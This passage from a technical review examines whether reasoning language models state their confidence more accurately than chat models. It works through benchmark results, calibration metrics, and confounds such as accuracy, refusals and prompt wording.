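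Han and colleagues then ran the same models on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems on which GPT-4 had stated 100% every time. o1 and o3-mini also stated 100% every time, and because about 96% of their answers were right, their calibration error was only 4. o3 was right just as often but stated 84% on average, which gave it an error of 24. When the prompt also asked for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's error fell to 9. o3 had looked the best calibrated on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, but it looked the worst on GSM8K. Its average confidence did fall with difficulty, from 84% on GSM8K to 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, while o1's fell only from 100% to 93%. But part of o3's good result on Humanity's Last Exam comes from a general tendency to state lower numbers.

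Later results don't show a consistent advantage for reasoning models either. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's August 2025 figures for five models on the text-only questions. Two chat models, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Amazon's Nova Micro, had calibration errors of 82 and 84, and three reasoning models had errors of 76 to 78. The reasoning models were about ten points more accurate, which is more than enough to explain their lower errors. By the same estimate as above, their stated confidence was 91% to 93%, compared with 87% to 88% for the chat models. One of the reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had an error of 78, up from 73 for the original, even though its accuracy had risen from 8.5% to 14.0%.

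By late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at about 46.5%, but one had an error of 20 and the other, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an error of 51. That 31-point difference is larger than the difference between the best reasoning model and the worst chat model in the original paper. Calibration on this test now seems to depend more on which company trained the model, and how, than on whether it reasons.

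Some of the remaining error comes from mistakes in the exam's answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this, according to Wikipedia. When a model's correct answer is marked wrong, its confidence in that answer counts as overconfidence. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so a 30% rate of mistakes in those subjects would affect roughly 5% of all questions. That is a meaningful part of a calibration error of 20, though it hardly matters for an error of 80.

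### Four reasoning models without a control group

A single hard exam can't show how reasoning models behave on ordinary questions. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, covered a wider range of difficulty. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets:

- ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions
- five of the harder subjects in MMLU, including abstract algebra and international law
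- StrategyQA, whose questions need an intermediate step that the question doesn't mention
- GPQA
- SimpleQA.

Each model was given four prompts. The simplest was a request for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, and the most elaborate was a request for five guesses with a confidence for each. The main results are averages over all four prompts.

The models mostly stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. They were fairly well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they got most questions right, and poorly calibrated on the other three datasets. Claude had the lowest expected calibration error overall, although DeepSeek-R1 did better on StrategyQA and GPQA. Gemini had the highest, and o3-mini's was almost as high. Claude was only a little over four percentage points more accurate than o3-mini, the least accurate of the four, so accuracy probably explains little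 of the difference in calibration between them.

Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are "typically overconfident" compared with perfect calibration, which chat models don't achieve either. The study included no chat models, so it can't show which kind of model is more overconfident. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models, which stated 80% to 100% confidence most of the time, though on different questions.

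The paper mentions one better figure from a model that doesn't reason, the ECE of GPT-4 on part of MMLU before its training on human feedback. This figure can't serve as a control because it measures token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and that version of GPT-4 was not yet a chat model.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested five models that their developers market as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six that the researchers classed as chat models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). They preregistered their main analyses.

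Five of the six question sets already existed, and the researchers built the sixth, LifeEval. A typical LifeEval question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The person's sex, the minimum age and the margin vary between questions, and the margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

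Nobody needs to know when any particular man died to score the answer. US government life tables give *q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*), the probability that a person of sex *s* who reaches age *i* will die at that age. For a person who has reached age *a*, the probability that a guess of *k* is right to within *r* years is then

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

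where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*. Ordinary questions reveal a success rate only across many answers, but in LifeEval each answer has its own true probability. The researchers can also make a question harder by narrowing the margin and leave everything else about it unchanged.

The reasoning models and chat models guessed about equally well. The reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time and the chat models 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time. But the reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also stated their confidence in finer steps. DeepSeek-V3 always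 gave a multiple of 5%, while R1 did so 29% of the time.

The chat models were poorly calibrated mostly because their confidence changed too little with the margin. Across all eleven models, guesses with a one-year margin had a 9.6% chance of being right, but the models stated 34.2% confidence. With a 20-year margin, the chance was 92.0% and they stated 80.5%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect.

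The simplest explanation is that stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. This can happen without any bias towards confidence. It would also explain why o3 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam and underconfident on GSM8K in Scale AI's tests. Whether a study finds a model overconfident therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are.

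Michael and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't fall at all. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated about the same confidence (80% on average) whether its answer had to be right to within one year or within 20.

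### Which models were actually reasoning?

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost certainly running without extended thinking in this study, so the study's labels are less reliable than they look. Both are hybrid models, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes their long reasoning as a mode that a user turns on. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which documents the same feature on Amazon's cloud, warns that the mode doesn't work with a modified temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Michael and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except o3.

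Their scores on LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, support the same conclusion. R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% to 97% right, while the two Claude models got 42% and 45%. Five of the six chat models scored between 29% and 38%. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 96.5%, so it was very probably reasoning at length. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* classifies it as a reasoning model.

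Moving these three models to the other group helps check the result. The table gives average ECE for the original groups, for groups based on whether the model was probably thinking, and for the two DeepSeek models alone. The averages for the five older sets use figures published to two decimal places.

| Question set | Reasoning / chat, as labelled | Thinking / not thinking, as inferred | DeepSeek-R1 / V3 |
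|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval (age at death) | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.44 | 0.05 / 0.32 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false facts) | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.11 |

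The advantage on LifeEval shrinks somewhat but remains. Without extended thinking, the two Claude models had ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 on LifeEval, both better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking (0.098), so long reasoning can't be the only way to do well on this test.

Claude Sonnet 4 was much less well calibrated on HaluEval, where the prompt presents an answer as the model's own earlier one and requests its confidence in that answer. Nearly half of the supplied answers were false, but Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the eleven models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, probably tested in the same mode, had an ECE of 0.08, so neither result is a good guide to Claude models in general.

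On the two sets of factual questions, BoolQ and SciQ, thinking made no difference on average. The big gap on LSAT-AR mostly reflects accuracy, since the thinking models got nearly everything right. The prompt also limited the written explanation to 100 words, which left chat models very little room to solve a puzzle but hardly affected models that had already worked through it in their thinking trace. The comparison covers only 86 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that any model failed to answer in a usable form.

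Differences in age and size also complicate the comparison. Claude Haiku 3 and the two Llama models are older or smaller than any model in the reasoning group, and they had the three highest ECEs on LifeEval. Without them, the original chat group's average falls from 0.150 to 0.102. That is still worse than any model in the original reasoning group, so weak chat models explain only part of the gap.

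DeepSeek-R1 and V3 are the closest pair, since they come from the same company and generation. They scored almost the same on LifeEval (54.4% and 53.3%), but R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124. R1 was also better calibrated on four of the other five sets, and about level on BoolQ. On the reading questions, R1 was better calibrated because it was more confident, not more cautious. It got 94% right and stated 87% confidence, while V3 got 95% right and stated only 73%.

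R1's result on LifeEval may depend heavily on memorized life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' written explanations for signs that they used specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in 71.5% of R1's answers and 0.7% of V3's. V3 may well have seen the same tables in training, but a model that reasons at length has room to recall the values and add them up. If R1 did that, the skill might not carry over to judging whether it is wrong about a point of history, because no published table gives that probability.

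The researchers repeated the analysis on answers with no sign of recall. The gap between the two DeepSeek models barely changed (0.034 against 0.130), but only 45 of R1's 751 answers were left, and those may not be typical. The two Claude models are better evidence that LifeEval doesn't depend on recall, since they had low ECEs even though less than 0.5% of their answers showed strong signs of recall. But they almost certainly ran without extended thinking, so their results aren't evidence about long reasoning.

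The missing experiment is to run one commercial model on the same questions with thinking on and then off. Some of Anthropic's current models would allow this. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, users can turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and up-front thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Users can't turn it off in models that Anthropic marks as "Always on", so a different model would have to serve as the control.

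## Is the gain more than a by-product of higher accuracy?

Much, but not all, of the reported gain in calibration is a by-product of higher accuracy. In most comparisons so far, the reasoning model also got more answers right. Higher accuracy lowers ECE for any overconfident model, even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### How accuracy lowers calibration error

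A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 40% of them right has an ECE of 0.50. If further training raises its accuracy to 80% but it still states 90% every time, its ECE falls to 0.10 and its Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.17. Its AUROC stays at 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to models whose confidence varies. If the model is overconfident in every bin, each gap in the ECE formula is simply confidence minus accuracy, and the weighted sum simplifies:

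$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a point if mean confidence stays the same. If the model is underconfident in some bins, ECE is larger than that difference, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence.

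*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models that are somewhat more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Suppose two overconfident models have the same average confidence in their right answers, *μ*<sub>1</sub>, and the same average confidence in their wrong ones, *μ*<sub>0</sub>. The more accurate model's ECE is then lower by the difference in accuracy multiplied by (1 − *μ*<sub>1</sub> + *μ*<sub>0</sub>). If both models average 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, a ten-point lead in accuracy lowers ECE by nine points.

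### What changed on competition maths

Some of the largest falls in ECE came from Zeng and colleagues' test on AIME competition maths problems. They report accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence, so the table below estimates it by adding the two. This assumes that each model was overconfident in every bin. The paper also gives a version of ECE that uses bins with equal numbers of answers. The two versions should match if the assumption holds, and they differ by at most 0.006 for these models, so the assumption looks reasonable.

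| Model | Kind | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 11.3% | 0.760 | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 46.7% | 0.342 | 81% |
| DeepCoder-14B | reasoning | 57.7% | 0.222 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 9.67% | 0.752 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% |
| Skywork-32B | reasoning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 23.0% | 0.570 | 80% |
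| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 82% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE was 0.51 lower than Qwen2.5-32B's, although it stated about five points more confidence. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 0.43 lower than V3's, and the two stated almost the same confidence (82% and 80%). In both pairs, the reasoning model's ECE was lower because its accuracy was higher and so closer to its stated confidence, which differed little from the chat model's. R1's stated confidence is still more accurate than V3's, but only because R1 solves more of the problems.

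Skywork-32B is the exception. It stated about 20 points less confidence than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which more than made up for its lower accuracy.

On the two science tests, GPQA and SuperGPQA, R1's stated confidence was roughly six or seven points lower than V3's. By the same estimate, higher accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the fall in ECE on these tests, and lower confidence accounts for the rest.

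Accuracy doesn't explain the change in AUROC so easily. On AIME, AUROC was 0.798 for V3 and 0.942 for R1. AUROC compares the confidence given to right answers with the confidence given to wrong ones, so higher accuracy doesn't change it if the spread of confidence within each group stays the same. The two models' mean confidence was about equal, so R1 must have given more confidence to its right answers and less to its wrong ones. AIME has only 60 problems, so both figures are imprecise, but the difference is large. On SuperGPQA, the two models' AUROC hardly differed.

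### Accuracy and calibration across datasets

Mei and colleagues looked for the same dependence within each of their four reasoning models. They averaged each model's accuracy and ECE over the four prompts, then correlated the two across the five datasets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An overconfident model that always stated the same confidence would have a correlation of exactly −1 between accuracy and ECE, because its ECE would rise by a point for every point of accuracy it lost. A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence on harder datasets, so Mei and colleagues expect its correlation to be near zero. They conclude that these models' stated confidence is generally untrustworthy on problems where their accuracy is low, and that Claude does relatively well.

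The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one rests on only five points, and a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. A model whose ECE rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 as its accuracy fell from 90% to 40% could also have a correlation of −1, even though its calibration would be excellent. The slope would be more informative. The study also has no control group, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy affects calibration differently in reasoning models than in chat models.

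### Models with equal accuracy

Accuracy can't explain a difference in ECE or AUROC between two equally accurate models. In the TriviaQA comparison, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct were almost equally accurate, and Yoon and colleagues' results include one pair with the same accuracy. GLM-4 and its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, both got 40.2% right on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA. GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.327 and GLM-4's was 0.460, which implies mean confidence of about 73% and 86% respectively. GLM-Z1's AUROC was also higher (0.572 against 0.516), but its confidence was still far too high and only slightly better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

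Reasoning models don't always have as clear a calibration advantage at equal accuracy. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of a choice among ten labelled ranges, the two Qwen models again had almost identical accuracy on TriviaQA (about 72%), but this time their ECEs were close, at 0.184 for the reasoning model and 0.195 for the chat model. The reasoning model's AUROC was still higher, at 0.806 against 0.735.

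Lower accuracy can also make a reasoning model look worse than it is. With the same bare-probability prompt on NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a higher ECE than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). It was also about eight points less accurate, while the two models' estimated mean confidence was almost the same, at 88% and 87%. The lower accuracy therefore explains nearly all of the difference in ECE. GLM-Z1 was better at ranking its answers, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.702.

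The reasoning models' advantage is clearer on LifeEval, where both groups were right a little over half the time. Michael and colleagues found that the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, compared with 66.5% for the chat models. In the DeepSeek pair, R1 also stated lower confidence than V3, at 57.2% compared with 63.7%.

Zeng and colleagues' factual tests include a counterexample. On questions that all the 32B chat and reasoning models attempted, Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were almost equally accurate (17.4% and 17.5%), but the reasoning model had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591). Skywork-32B, with 17.1% accuracy, had an ECE of 0.600, close to the chat model's. But on the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and V3 attempted, R1's accuracy was only 7 points higher (34.6% against 27.5%), while its ECE was 18 points lower (0.317 against 0.496), so accuracy explains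 less than half of the improvement in ECE.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Equally accurate pairs are rare, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for accuracy instead. They compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off at three sizes, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at high and low effort at two sizes. They also compared three pairs of larger and smaller models. Across these eight pairs and five datasets, the gap in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the gap in ECE. The more accurate model usually looked better calibrated, especially when its lead in accuracy was larger.

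They then repeated each comparison in three ways:

- **Shared outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which was typically 78% of them.
- **Reweighting.** They kept every answer but weighted the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matched the other model's. To bring R1's 68% on AIME down to V3's 23%, for example, each right answer would count as 0.34 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.41.
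- **Shared answers.** They had both models rate the same pool of answers, which included each model's own.

The researchers measured stated confidence by showing each model its own full response in a separate prompt and asking for a number from 0 to 100. In the thinking comparisons, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse after the adjustment. These reversals reached 60% with reweighting and 50% with shared outcomes, rates at which the unadjusted ranking predicts the adjusted one no better than chance. Across all the comparisons, reversals were also much more common when the models' accuracy differed by more than ten points, as would be expected if accuracy was causing them.

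These figures don't show that thinking makes stated confidence worse, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it does. Two of the five thinking comparisons compare more reasoning with less, because GPT-OSS still reasons at low effort. The count also gives the same weight to a small reversal between two nearly equal models as to a large reversal.

More basically, reweighting can penalise a model for being rightly confident. Suppose one model always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, and another always states 50% and is right 40% of the time. The first has an ECE of zero and the second 0.10. Reweighting the first model's answers to 40% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.40, so it now looks much worse calibrated than the second. The method assumes that a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers would stay the same if it were less accurate, but a well-calibrated model's confidence would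 fall. The reversals are good evidence that raw ECE rankings are unreliable, but the adjusted rankings aren't necessarily correct either.

### Measures that accuracy affects less

AUROC avoids this problem. Reweighting doesn't change it at all, because every right answer gets the same weight and so does every wrong one.

But AUROC depends partly on ability. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that the information a model has for answering a question also limits how well it can judge its answer. A model that is better at the task may therefore get a higher AUROC without being any better at using what it knows to judge its answers.

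They recommend the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that divides meta-*d′* by *d′*. *d′* measures how well the model distinguishes between the two possible answers to a two-choice question. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is 1 when the ratings use all the information behind the answers, and lower when they use only some of it.

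Servajean and Servajean tested three models, including GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking off. On a task of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, GPT-5 and DeepSeek didn't differ clearly in ability, but GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.16 higher, which is consistent with a benefit from reasoning. However, the third model, Mistral Medium, had an M-ratio 0.20 higher than DeepSeek's on the same task, so GPT-5's higher M-ratio could just as easily come from how each company trains its models. On a task of spotting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's *d′* was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as a practical difference.

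The M-ratio suits only questions with two possible answers, but most tests that compare reasoning models with chat models use open-ended questions or more than two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which studied token probabilities, dropped the ratio for open-ended questions because forcing them into a two-answer format pushes it towards 1 whatever the model does. Researchers also dispute whether the ratio is fully independent of ability.

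The Brier score offers a simpler check that works with any format. If a model with accuracy *a* states the same confidence for every answer, the lowest Brier score it can get is *a*(1 − *a*), by stating *a*. It can score lower only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. A higher score may just mean that the model is very overconfident.

On the maths part of SuperGPQA, all four of Yoon and colleagues' chat baselines scored worse than they would have by stating their own average accuracy on every question. Qwen2.5-Instruct, for example, scored 0.295, when doing this would have given 0.250 (lower is better). Among the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.218, better than the 0.242 it would have got this way. OR1-Preview also did better, and GLM-Z1 did slightly better, but EXAONE-Deep did worse. On the non-maths part, every chat and reasoning model did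 worse.

A comparison of one model with thinking on and off would be most informative on questions where both modes are about equally accurate. It would report AUROC and mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Researchers could also use half of the questions to correct each mode's general overconfidence, then compare the modes on the other half to see whether any advantage goes beyond a shift in overall confidence. Questions with known probabilities, like those in LifeEval, would also help, because a model can't look better calibrated on them just because its accuracy rose to match the confidence it would have stated anyway.

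## Does the answer change with the kind of question?

Yes. On problems a model can work out, such as competition maths and logic puzzles, reasoning models have mostly stated their confidence more accurately than chat models. On factual questions, the results conflict, and some small reasoning models did worse than their chat counterparts.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but can't check who won an engineering award in 2010 without looking it up, which tests of factual recall don't allow. A failed check is a good reason for the model to lower its confidence.

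### What thinking can add to a question of fact

Thinking helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three hybrid models on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, with thinking on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, every model answered more of the questions correctly at least once.

Part of the gain comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking trace with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts that lead to the answer. The model invents some of those facts, and traces with invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

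Thinking does much less for facts that the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't stored. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this limit formally, for facts that nobody could infer from the question. Let *A* be the right answer to a question *c*, p̂ the trained model, and R̂ its final response after any amount of thinking. Then

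$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. Searching for the answer can add information, and it helped far more than extra thinking in a test on climate statements by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*.

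This limit applies to accuracy, not calibration. A model that knows nothing about an award can still be well calibrated if it states a confidence near zero. Thinking could help the model notice that it recalls nothing relevant, or it could lead the model to invent details that make a guess look well supported.

The contrast between facts and reasoning problems also has exceptions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a question. On TriviaQA, solving the question first hardly improved calibration, as expected for factual recall. But on logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less well calibrated after solving them.

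### Results on SimpleQA and FreshQA

Zeng and colleagues tested their chat and reasoning models on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change and questions with false premises. They calculated ECE and AUROC only on the questions each model attempted. The last column gives the number of questions each model left unanswered across both sets.

| Model | Kind | SimpleQA ECE / AUROC | FreshQA ECE / AUROC | Unanswered |
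|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 0.625 / 0.622 | 0.436 / 0.726 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | imitation | 0.719 / 0.613 | 0.523 / 0.754 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | imitation, then RL | 0.705 / 0.632 | 0.514 / 0.738 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.623 / 0.615 | 0.438 / 0.732 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 0.702 / 0.611 | 0.483 / 0.769 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | imitation, then RL | 0.624 / 0.615 | 0.442 / 0.789 | 63 |
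| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.515 / 0.695 | 0.356 / 0.740 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 0.324 / 0.705 | 0.299 / 0.767 | 81 |

The models trained to imitate reasoning traces had a higher ECE than the chat models at both sizes and on both tests. Further reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference at 32B but little of it at 14B. DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than V3, although its ECE of 0.324 is still poor.

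The small reasoning models matched the chat models' AUROC on SimpleQA and slightly exceeded it on FreshQA. Their confidence therefore separated correct from incorrect answers at least as well, although they overstated it more.

Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer about half of all the questions, even though the prompt asked for its best guess, while the two 32B reasoning models declined fewer than 2%. Training on reasoning traces seems to remove the tendency to decline, even in a model that already has it. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen from a base model that had never learned to decline, which could explain its low rate, so Zeng and colleagues also checked two reasoning models whose developers had started from finished chat models. These left only 43 and 78 questions unanswered, compared with 2,492 and 1,107 for chat models of the same size.

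### Why unanswered questions affect ECE

A chat model that skips the questions it finds hardest is graded on an easier set. Suppose two models state 80% confidence whenever they answer. Of 100 questions, 50 cover fairly well-known facts, and each model can answer 15 of those correctly. The other 50 are obscure, and each model would answer only one correctly.

The reasoning model answers all 100 questions and gets 16% right, so its ECE is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. The chat model declines the 50 obscure ones and gets 30% of the rest right, so its ECE is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The chat model appears better calibrated, even though the two models are equally overconfident on every question they both answered.

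Leaving out unanswered questions also gives the chat model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that, with SimpleQA's confidence prompt, models almost always state a confidence near zero when they decline to answer. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, half of the chat model's responses would have no calibration error, and its ECE would fall to 0.25. Researchers should compare the accuracy of stated numbers on questions that both models answered, but include refusals when comparing how well the models warn their users.

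Zeng and colleagues did the first of these, combining SimpleQA and FreshQA. They also reported results on the questions that only the reasoning model attempted. The mean confidence figures in the table are again estimates, equal to accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | Accuracy, both attempted | Mean confidence, both attempted | Accuracy, chat model declined | Mean confidence, chat model declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
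| Qwen2.5-14B (chat) | 12.5% | 72% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.5% | 80% | 2.4% | 74% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 10.0% | 78% | 2.8% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 17.4% | 77% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 82% | 3.7% | 75% |
| Skywork-32B | 17.1% | 77% | 3.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 27.5% | 77% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 66% | 11.4% | 49% |

The chat models mostly declined the right questions, since the small reasoning models got less than 4% of them right. But this selection explains little of the difference in ECE. At 14B, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.094 higher than the chat model's on the shared questions, the same as on all of SimpleQA. At 32B, the difference was 0.049 on the shared questions, compared with 0.079 on SimpleQA and 0.045 on FreshQA, so selection may explain some of it. The imitation models stated more confidence than the chat models on the same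 questions.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, stated much lower confidence on the questions that V3 had declined, which suggests that some of its uncertainty showed up in the number instead of in a refusal to answer. The small reasoning models also rarely declined, but they stated 69% to 75% confidence on questions they almost always got wrong.

### Why the tests of factual recall disagree

On TriviaQA and NonambigQA, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models. Model size can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-32B against Qwen2.5-32B. Size may explain why R1 did so much better than the small reasoning models in Zeng and colleagues' test, but R1 was also trained differently.

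Freedom to decline probably explains little either, given the results on shared questions. That leaves the difficulty of the questions and the prompt.

The questions differed greatly in difficulty. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 72.7% right on TriviaQA and only 7.3% on SimpleQA. If its confidence on SimpleQA rarely fell below 55%, as in Yoon and colleagues' test, its ECE there could hardly be below 0.5. Even for one model, ECE can vary greatly with the facts a test covers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, before any extra training, had an ECE of 0.178 on one kind of factual question and 0.542 on others.

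Difficulty doesn't always remove the benefit of reasoning, however. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, wrote 938 questions about Korean culture and tested several models with and without reasoning. The questions are hard, and no model got more than about a third of them right. As in SimpleQA, ECE covers attempted questions only, but these models attempted at least 93% of them, so selection can't have had much effect. The first figure in each cell is without reasoning:

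| Model | Accuracy when attempted | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3% → 8.1% | 0.899 → 0.766 | 95% → 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.1% → 12.3% | 0.847 → 0.732 | 94% → 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.6% → 12.6% | 0.819 → 0.746 | 93% → 87% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED-14B | 33.6% → 34.5% | 0.615 → 0.558 | 95% → 90% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.4% → 16.3% | 0.684 → 0.774 | 86% → 94% |

Reasoning lowered ECE at all six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. According to the paper's text, it slightly raised ECE for small models such as Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, but the paper's table shows falls of 0.04 and 0.07. Most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence, since accuracy rose by at most about three points. But calibration was very poor to begin with. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B stated about 95% confidence while getting one answer in twenty right, and it was still extremely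 overconfident with reasoning.

EXAONE 4.0-32B, by contrast, became slightly less accurate and more confident. Ko and colleagues suggest that differences in how developers train their models to reason may explain why EXAONE's accuracy didn't improve. Those differences could also explain why its confidence rose.

The prompt also seems to matter. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of one of ten labelled ranges, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage in ECE on TriviaQA almost disappeared. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, and their small reasoning models did no better than the chat models on SimpleQA with any of three prompts.

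One of those prompts asked for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.623 to 0.506 but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500. So even the best SimpleQA result for a reasoning model depends on the prompt. Question difficulty and the prompt probably both contribute to the conflict between the two studies. Testing the ten labelled ranges on SimpleQA would help separate their effects.

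### Does reasoning make models less willing to decline?

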